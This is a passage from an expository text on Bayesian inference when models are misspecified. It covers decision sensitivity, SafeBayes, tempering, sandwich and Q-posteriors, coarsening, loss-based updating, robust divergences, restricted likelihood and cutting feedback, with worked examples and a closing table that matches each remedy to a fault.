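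where λ grows with C. Reweighting the existing draws is therefore enough to calculate it. For the medicine, a C of 0.058 can raise the probability of spoilage from 0.001% to 1%. Shifting the whole posterior by a third of its standard deviation gives the same KL divergence, so the decision is not very secure.

This worst case is pessimistic because it puts all the change where the losses are highest. The same shift of the whole posterior would raise the probability of spoilage only to about 0.005%. Watson and Holmes analyse a fictitious example in which a health service must choose between funding a vaccine and continuing to treat patients who fall ill. Treatment has a slightly lower expected loss but a greater risk of large losses, so a very small C is enough to make the vaccine look better. When they gave the draws random weights instead, the vaccine never became more likely than treatment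 to be the better choice. They say that how to choose C is still an open problem. A published comment, *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks* (2016), expresses doubt that the approach extends easily beyond choices between two actions.

A reversal also matters less if the alternatives are almost equally good. Watson and Holmes compared schedules for breast cancer screening, and the best started at age 59 and repeated every 15 months. Tiny changes to the model made a different schedule best, but the leading schedules had nearly the same expected loss.

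Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, separate two sources of error in an expected cost. Posterior sensitivity measures the effect of errors in the distribution of θ. For many measures of distance between distributions, it is proportional to how much the expected cost varies with θ across the posterior. Likelihood sensitivity measures the effect of errors in the distribution of outcomes for each θ, and is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost when θ is known, averaged over the posterior. More data can reduce posterior sensitivity to zero, but it usually can't do the same for likelihood sensitivity.

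In their example, a seller sets a price without knowing exactly how demand depends on it. Expected revenue is highest at a price of $5, where it is $12.50. At that price, their formulas give a posterior sensitivity of 89 and a likelihood sensitivity of 21. If the seller learned the demand curve exactly, posterior sensitivity would fall to zero but likelihood sensitivity would still be 21. Cutting the price to $4 reduces expected revenue by only 4%, to $12, and lowers posterior sensitivity to 57 and likelihood sensitivity to 17. A seller who doubts the model might prefer the lower price.

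Both methods start from the working posterior, so an overconfident posterior can make a decision look safer than it is. Correcting the double counting lowers the C needed to reverse the decision about the medicine from 0.058 to 0.011, so the narrower posterior had made the decision look about five times as robust. Posterior sensitivity has the same weakness, because it is zero whenever the posterior has shrunk to a single value, even a wrong one.

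## Changing the update rule when the model is known to be wrong

When a check shows that a model is wrong, the best remedy is usually a better model. But sometimes nobody knows how to build one, or it would be too slow to fit or too complicated to interpret. Statisticians have therefore proposed ways to keep the wrong model and change Bayes' rule instead.

### A regression in which standard Bayes fails

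Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, built an example in which standard Bayesian inference fits badly although a good simple model is available. They first generated each outcome by adding up four variables, multiplying the sum by 0.1 and adding normal noise with a variance of 1/40. The analyst has 50 variables and does not know that only four matter. The candidates are linear models that use the first p variables, for every p from 0 to 50, and the posterior averages over all of them. Standard Bayes worked very well on these initial data.

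They then used coin flips to replace about half the observations with "easy" points, where every variable and the outcome are exactly zero. They also doubled the noise variance of the other observations to 1/20, which keeps the average at 1/40. The best candidate is still the model with four variables, and the candidates are wrong only in assuming the same noise at every point. The posterior now favoured models with far too many variables, even though the easy points fit the best model perfectly. Up to about 100 observations, the squared error of its predictions averaged about three times that of the best model. Recovery took longer when there were 100 variables to choose from.

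The log-loss guarantee for Bayesian averages helps to explain this. Each candidate has a single noise level for all points, but an average over many sets of coefficients does not. The sets give nearly the same prediction when all the variables are zero and different predictions elsewhere, so their average can have a very narrow predictive distribution at the easy points and a wider one at the others. That improves its log-loss even if most of the coefficients are bad.

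Suppose the averaged prediction has a variance of 1/400 at the easy points and 1/40 at the noisy ones. At each easy point, its log-density is then ½ log 10, or 1.15, higher than the best model's. At a noisy point, an error of b in the predicted mean lowers the log-density by 20b² on average. The averaged prediction could therefore match the best model's log-loss even if its mean were off by about 0.24 at every noisy point, which would more than double the squared error there.

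van Ommen (2015), in *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, measured this effect in one run of the experiment. After about 90 observations, the averaged predictions were more than 30 units of log-loss ahead of the best model. If the model and prior were right, the chance of such a lead would be below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Someone who only wants a low log-loss should therefore keep standard Bayes, but it is a poor choice here for estimating coefficients or minimising squared error.

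Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, raises the likelihood to a power η and uses the data to choose η. It tries 25 values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the observations in order, computes a posterior from the earlier ones and scores the next one. The score is the average of the separate log-losses, not the log-loss of the averaged prediction:

$$E_\theta\bigl[-\log p(y_i;\theta)\bigr]\quad\text{instead of}\quad-\log E_\theta\bigl[p(y_i;\theta)\bigr]$$

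SafeBayes keeps the η with the lowest total score, where each score is the posterior-weighted average of the hypotheses' separate losses. This average can be higher than the loss of the averaged prediction. For a fair coin and equally weighted hypotheses that the probability of heads is 1/4 or 3/4, the averaged prediction loses 0.69 per flip, while the separate losses average 0.84. Mixing bad hypotheses cannot improve SafeBayes's score, so a low total means that the posterior favours hypotheses that predict well individually.

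In the experiment, SafeBayes quickly found the model with four variables. It needed about twice as many observations for a given accuracy as it did without the easy points, which is expected when half the observations carry almost no information. When the model was right, SafeBayes was slightly worse than standard Bayes. Choosing η by maximising the evidence, a seemingly natural Bayesian approach, tends to give values near 1 and did not solve the problem.

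It is unclear how often this kind of failure happens in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their design as "evilly chosen", and the effect was smaller when the easy points had a little noise. They showed the failure in simulations but did not prove it. An earlier proof that a version of SafeBayes finds the best model applies only when likelihood ratios have a fixed upper limit, and in normal models they have none. SafeBayes is also slow, because trying 25 powers on 100 observations requires computing 2,500 posteriors.

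### Tempering to correct the width

SafeBayes produces a tempered posterior, which has the general form

$$\pi_w(\theta\mid y)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\,L(\theta)^w$$

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power w, so that n observations count as wn. The most common reason to temper is that the ordinary posterior is too narrow. When a normal model assumed a variance of 1 for readings with a variance of 4, its 95% intervals contained the mean only 67% of the time. A power of 1/4 doubles the width of the intervals and restores 95% coverage. With one parameter and a large sample, the right power is V/J, where V is the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum and J is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope for one observation.

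V and J are usually unknown, so analysts estimate the power from the data. Jewson lists several methods, including one by Syring and Martin (2019) that targets coverage directly. It resamples the data many times, computes an interval from each resample, and adjusts the power until 95% of the intervals contain the original estimate.

If the model was right, a power of 1/4 wastes three-quarters of the data. Tempering also leaves the model's predictions of new data almost unchanged. In the example, the model's variance is still fixed at 1, so its 95% prediction intervals contain only about 67% of new readings. Tempering does not change the KL-closest parameter either, so if 5% of an instrument's readings are stuck at 20, the tempered posterior for a normal model still concentrates around the average of all the readings.

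### Sandwich corrections for several parameters

When a model has several parameters, raising the likelihood to a single power may not correct the intervals for all of them. A normal model with unknown mean and variance, fitted to exponential data, gave an interval of the right width for the mean but one half as wide as it should be for the variance. A power of 1/4 corrects the interval for the variance but makes the interval for the mean twice as wide as it should be.

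In *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, Ulrich Müller proposes replacing the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with the sandwich covariance. For the exponential data, this gives both intervals the right width. It also gives a correlation of 0.71 between the two estimates, which are uncorrelated in the ordinary posterior. An analyst with useful prior information can treat the same normal distribution as a likelihood and multiply it by the prior, as *A Bayesian ‘sandwich’ for variance estimation* (2022) describes.

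The correction needs no new constant, but the sample must be large enough for the estimates to be nearly normal and for J to be estimated reliably. It also discards the shape of the original posterior, which might have been skewed for good reason. The corrected posterior is still centred on the KL-closest parameter, and *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* points out that how this parameter relates to the quantities economists set out to measure remains an open question.

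The Q-posterior gets the same widths in another way. Nott, Drovandi and Frazier (2023), in *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models*, explain that it uses the slope of the log-likelihood as the data, since the slope should average zero at the KL-closest parameter. Let m(θ) be the total slope and W an estimate of its variance per observation. With one parameter and W constant, the Q-posterior is

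$$\pi_Q(\theta\mid y)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{m(\theta)^2}{2nW}\right)$$

For the normal model that assumes a variance of 1, m(θ) is n(ȳ − θ), where ȳ is the average reading, and W is about 4. With a flat prior, this therefore gives the correct posterior standard deviation, 2/√n, without anyone having to choose a power.

### Allowing for slightly corrupted data

These corrections deal with random variation between samples, but they cannot deal with an error shared by all the data, such as a small bias in a thermometer. Miller and Dunson (2015) propose a method for such errors in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*. They imagine ideal data X that follow the model exactly, and treat the observed data x as a slightly corrupted copy. Ordinary updating assumes that X equals x, but they compute a "coarsened" posterior by assuming only that X and x have similar distributions.

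Let p̂ₓ and p̂_X be the observed and ideal frequencies of each outcome. We suppose that the KL divergence between them is below some limit R. Since R is unknown, it gets an exponential prior with mean 1/α. The chance that R exceeds a given divergence is then e to the power of minus α times that divergence, so

$$\pi(\theta\mid \text{close})\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\,E\!\left[e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p_x\|\hat p_X)}\,\Big|\,\theta\right]$$

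The ideal frequencies vary randomly around the model's probabilities p_θ with a variance of order 1/n. The exponential factor allows a further discrepancy with a variance of order 1/α. The two variances add, which gives

$$\pi(\theta\mid \text{close})\;\approx\;\text{const}\cdot\pi(\theta)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\hat p_x\|p_\theta)}{1/n+1/\alpha}\right)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\,L(\theta)^{\alpha/(\alpha+n)}$$

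The last step works because n times the KL divergence of the observed frequencies from p_θ is −log L(θ) plus a constant. Coarsening is therefore approximately tempering with a power that shrinks as the data grow. If α is 100, 100 observations count as 50, 10,000 count as about 99, and no amount of data counts as more than 100. Miller and Dunson derive the approximation for data with finitely many possible outcomes and extend it to continuous data by a heuristic argument.

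Suppose we want to know whether a coin is fair. Our prior probability that it is fair is one half, and if it isn't, our prior for its chance of heads is uniform. We think recording errors might shift the frequency of heads by about 0.02. Near 1/2, a shift of ε gives a KL divergence of about 2ε², so α should be 1/(2 × 0.02²), or 1,250. Miller and Dunson use this value for a fair coin whose recorded results come up heads 51% of the time. The table assumes that exactly 51% of the recorded flips are heads.

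| Flips | Ordinary probability that the coin is fair | Coarsened probability that the coin is fair |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 96% |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 2 million | 96% |

With 56% heads in 100,000 flips, the coarsened probability falls to 0.4%, so the method still detects an error much larger than the tolerance.

Coarsening also helps with the thermometer that reads 0.01 degrees too high. After a million readings, the ordinary 95% interval almost never contained the true temperature. With α at 10,000, the posterior's standard deviation cannot fall below 0.01 degrees, so the interval almost always contains the true temperature.

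In another of Miller and Dunson's examples, the data form two skewed groups, but the model assumes that each group is normally distributed. As the sample grows, the ordinary posterior adds more small groups to reproduce the skewness, while the coarsened posterior settles on two groups.

However, the posterior never narrows to a single value. With α at 100, the standard deviation for a roughly fair coin's chance of heads stays near 0.05 however often we flip it. If the corruption is smaller than expected, the posterior is wider than it needs to be. The analyst also has to choose α, which requires some idea of how large the corruption could be.

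### Updating with a loss instead of a likelihood

All these methods still use the model's log-likelihood. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replace it with a loss that measures how badly a parameter value fits the data. They start from the fact that the ordinary posterior solves a minimisation problem. For any distribution q over θ,

$$E_q\bigl[-\log L(\theta)\bigr]+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)\;=\;\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid y)\bigr)-\log Z$$

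The first term on the left measures how badly q fits the data, and the second measures how far q has moved from the prior. On the right, only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q is the posterior. If we put another loss ℓ(θ,y) in place of −log L(θ), the same argument gives

$$\pi_\ell(\theta\mid y)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\,e^{-\ell(\theta,y)}$$

Bissiri and colleagues also prove that a coherent update must use the KL divergence as the penalty for moving away from the prior. An update is coherent if two batches of data give the same result whether we use them together or one after the other.

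The parameter is now the value that minimises the expected loss, so it can have a meaning without a model of the data. To estimate a median, for example, the loss can be the sum of the absolute differences |y − θ|. For the instrument with 5% of its readings stuck at 20, the median of all the readings is 0.07 and the mean is 1. Bissiri and colleagues also analyse the survival of 918 colon cancer patients, using a loss from the statistician David Cox's standard method. The method compares each patient who died with those still at risk at that time, so it needs no model of how the underlying risk changes over the years.

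The posterior depends on the scale of the loss, which can be arbitrary. Measuring a loss in cents instead of dollars multiplies it by 100. The best value of θ stays the same, but with a flat prior the posterior becomes ten times narrower. A likelihood's scale is not arbitrary, because its probabilities must add up to 1. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that analysts must calibrate the loss against the prior for the posterior to keep a probabilistic meaning.

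Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to choose the weight on the loss, without recommending one over the others. An analyst can match the posterior's intervals to confidence intervals, decide how many observations the prior should count as, or make the expected loss from one observation equal to the expected loss from the prior. For squared error and a normal prior, the last method gives a weight of 1/(2σ²), the same as in a normal likelihood, where σ² is the variance of the data.

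Bissiri and colleagues call the result a valid update of beliefs. Their argument gives a good reason to use the exponential form, but it does not determine the weight, which controls how concentrated the posterior is. Jewson points out that the minimisation does not guarantee that the posterior's uncertainty is meaningful. A loss that targets only a median also gives no predictive distribution for new data.

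### Limiting the pull of outliers

Some losses keep the model but reduce the effect of readings that it considers very unlikely. One of them comes from the β-divergence, an alternative to the KL divergence with a constant β above 1. For one reading y, the loss is

$$\ell_\beta(\theta,y)=-\frac{p(y;\theta)^{\beta-1}}{\beta-1}+\frac1\beta\int p(z;\theta)^\beta\,dz$$

As β approaches 1, updating with this loss approaches ordinary updating. For a normal model with a fixed variance, the integral is the same for every θ, so only the first term affects the posterior. Its slope is the slope of the log-likelihood multiplied by p(y;θ) to the power β − 1, a factor that is tiny for a distant outlier. The table shows how strongly one reading pulls on the centre, for noise with a standard deviation or scale of 1.

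| Distance from the centre | Normal likelihood | Absolute loss | Cauchy likelihood | β-divergence, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 0.10 | less than 10⁻¹⁶ |

Jewson and colleagues used a β of 1.22 on data in which one-tenth of the points were outliers. The fitted normal and Student's t models had given very different predictions on these data. With the new loss, the two models gave similar predictions, and both described the main group of points.

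They also prove that this kind of stability holds more generally. Suppose each parameter value of either model has a counterpart in the other within ε in total variation, no density exceeds M, and β is above 1 and at most 2. For each model, we measure the β-divergence between its posterior predictions and the true distribution. Under some conditions on how the posteriors concentrate, the two results differ by at most

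$$\frac{M^{\beta-1}(3\beta-2)}{\beta(\beta-1)}\,\varepsilon$$

plus terms that vanish with more data. If β is 1.2, M is 0.4 and ε is 0.05, this is 0.28, compared with a largest possible value of about 4.2. A similar bound applies when the model stays the same and the distribution of the data changes by ε. Their corresponding result for ordinary updating requires the logarithms of the two models' densities to be close everywhere, even in the far tails, where people know least.

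The β-divergence works even though total variation allows the narrow gaps that cause brittleness. In ordinary updating, a single reading in a gap of zero density rules out a parameter value permanently. With β at 1.2 and densities of at most 0.4, the same reading adds at most about 4.2 to that value's loss, which a few dozen other readings can easily outweigh. As β approaches 1, the update approaches the ordinary one and this bound grows without limit, so ordinary updating has no such protection.

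If the normal model is right, estimating the mean with a β of 1.2 takes about 4% more readings than ordinary updating, and with a β of 2 about 54% more. The loss also needs calibrating, because with a β of 1.2 and a correct normal model, the intervals are 23% too wide unless we multiply the loss by about 1.5. Extreme readings are not always mistakes, so an insurer that wants the average cost per claim should not use a loss that ignores the largest claims.

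### Comparing each value with its rivals

The rho-posterior, which Baraud and Birgé proposed in 2020, also limits the effect of each reading, but does so by comparing parameter values in pairs. *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (Khribch and Alquier, 2026) illustrates the need for it with a model in which readings are uniform between 0 and θ. Suppose 998 of 1,000 readings are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other two are 0.3 and 0.6. Setting θ to 0.1 describes nearly all the data but makes the last two readings impossible, so the ordinary posterior concentrates just above 0.6.

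The rho-posterior replaces the log-likelihood ratio of a rival θ′ to θ with a function that always lies between −1 and 1:

$$\psi(r)=\frac{\sqrt r-1}{\sqrt r+1},\qquad r=\frac{p(y;\theta')}{p(y;\theta)}$$

If θ is 0.6 and the rival is 0.1, each of the 998 small readings counts 0.42 in the rival's favour, and each of the other two counts 1 against the rival. The average is 0.42 in the rival's favour, so the comparison clearly favours 0.1. The original rho-posterior scores each θ by its result against its strongest rival. Finding that rival requires searching the whole parameter space for every θ, which made the method impractical.

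Khribch and Alquier replace the strongest rival with a smooth average that gives strong rivals the most weight. They prove bounds on the squared Hellinger distance between the resulting posterior and the true distribution. These bounds hold for any sample size, even if the model is wrong. They also extend to approximations that take about as long to fit as standard approximate posteriors.

The guarantee is weak in absolute terms. One term in the explicit bound is 52 times the squared Hellinger distance from the truth to the best value in the model. Squared Hellinger distances never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless this squared distance is below about 0.02.

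That bound also uses a conservative weight for the data. When two values of θ are close, ψ is about a quarter of the log-likelihood ratio, and the chosen weight multiplies the average of ψ by n/8. In a large sample from a correct smooth model, this has nearly the same effect as raising the likelihood to the power 1/32. The intervals would be more than five times as wide as necessary, so anyone who needs accurate intervals would have to calibrate the weight.

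### A better model, or one with heavier tails

A model that describes the fault avoids most of these drawbacks. If an instrument sometimes fails, the model can include an unknown share of faulty readings with a very wide distribution. The posterior then gives the probability that each reading is faulty, and its predictions allow for future faults. The analyst doesn't have to calibrate a loss. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, a model with a separate noise level for the easy points would have solved the problem.

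Heavier tails are a simpler change, and a Cauchy model removed nearly all of the faulty instrument's error. But Jewson cites work by Gagnon and Hayashi (2023) showing that outliers can sometimes still influence a linear regression with Student's t errors. Statisticians have therefore proposed models with even heavier tails.

Miller and Dunson argue against always enlarging the model. If a simple model describes the phenomenon well and only contamination spoils the fit, a more complicated model may fit the contamination, and its parameters may be harder to interpret. This objection is strongest when scientists want to understand a few meaningful parameters, and weaker when they only want good predictions.

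### Using only the parts you trust

Another option is to discard information that the model cannot describe. Restricted likelihood methods update on a summary S(y) of the data instead of the data themselves:

$$\pi(\theta\mid S(y))\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\,p(S(y);\theta)$$

If the normal model uses only the median of the faulty instrument's 1,000 readings, the posterior is centred at about 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The correct value, 0, is then less than two standard deviations from the centre, compared with about 30 when the model uses every reading. More readings shrink the standard deviation but not the remaining error, so with 100,000 readings 0 would be about 17 standard deviations away. If the normal model were right, using the median would require 57% more readings for the same precision.

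Nott and colleagues compared two remedies on a dataset of insect damage to carrots that contains one extreme outlier. The restricted posterior moved slightly away from the ordinary posterior because the outlier had less influence, but its width was similar. The Q-posterior had nearly the same centre as the ordinary posterior but thicker tails. An analyst who thinks the outlier is a mistake would prefer the restricted posterior, but the Q-posterior is more suitable if the outlier is genuine and only the stated uncertainty is wrong.

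Sometimes only one part of a model is doubtful. Suppose data X depend on a parameter φ, and data Y depend on both φ and another parameter ζ. If the model for Y is wrong, ordinary updating lets Y distort the estimate of φ as well. Cutting feedback prevents this by learning φ from X alone and then learning ζ from Y for each plausible φ:

$$\pi_{\text{cut}}(\zeta,\varphi\mid X,Y)=\pi(\varphi\mid X)\,\pi(\zeta\mid\varphi,Y)$$

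Nott and colleagues simulated 100 groups with 10 readings each. The model assumed that the groups' means came from a normal distribution, but they set one group's mean about seven standard deviations from the centre. This mean distorted the ordinary posterior's estimate of that group's noise level. With feedback cut, the estimate depended only on the spread of readings within the group and was more accurate.

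If the model for Y is right, cutting throws away useful information about φ. It can also be slow, because a general method runs a separate calculation of ζ for each sampled value of φ. A compromise is to raise the doubtful part of the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 cuts feedback completely and 1 gives ordinary updating. Nott and colleagues doubt that any single rule for choosing this power will be best for every problem.

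### Matching the remedy to the fault

If the fault is easy to describe, the first choice is to extend the model to include it. Otherwise, the remedy depends on what the checks showed and what the analyst wants to learn.

| Fault | Remedy | What the analyst gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The width is wrong for one parameter | Tempering, with a power that restores coverage | Precision, if the model was right and the power is below 1 |
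| The widths are wrong for several parameters | Sandwich correction or Q-posterior | Reliability in small samples |
| A small error affects all the data | Coarsening | Certainty, however much data arrive; someone must choose α |
| Averaging hides bad individual models | SafeBayes | Computing time and some log-loss |
| Some readings are mistakes | Heavier tails, a β-divergence or a rho-posterior | Some precision; a new loss also needs calibrating |
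| No credible model exists, but one quantity matters | A loss that targets that quantity | Predictions of new data, and a natural scale for the uncertainty |
| The model cannot reproduce some features of the data | Restricted likelihood | The information in those features |
| One part of a larger model is doubtful | Cutting feedback, fully or partly | What that part could have added about the shared parameters |
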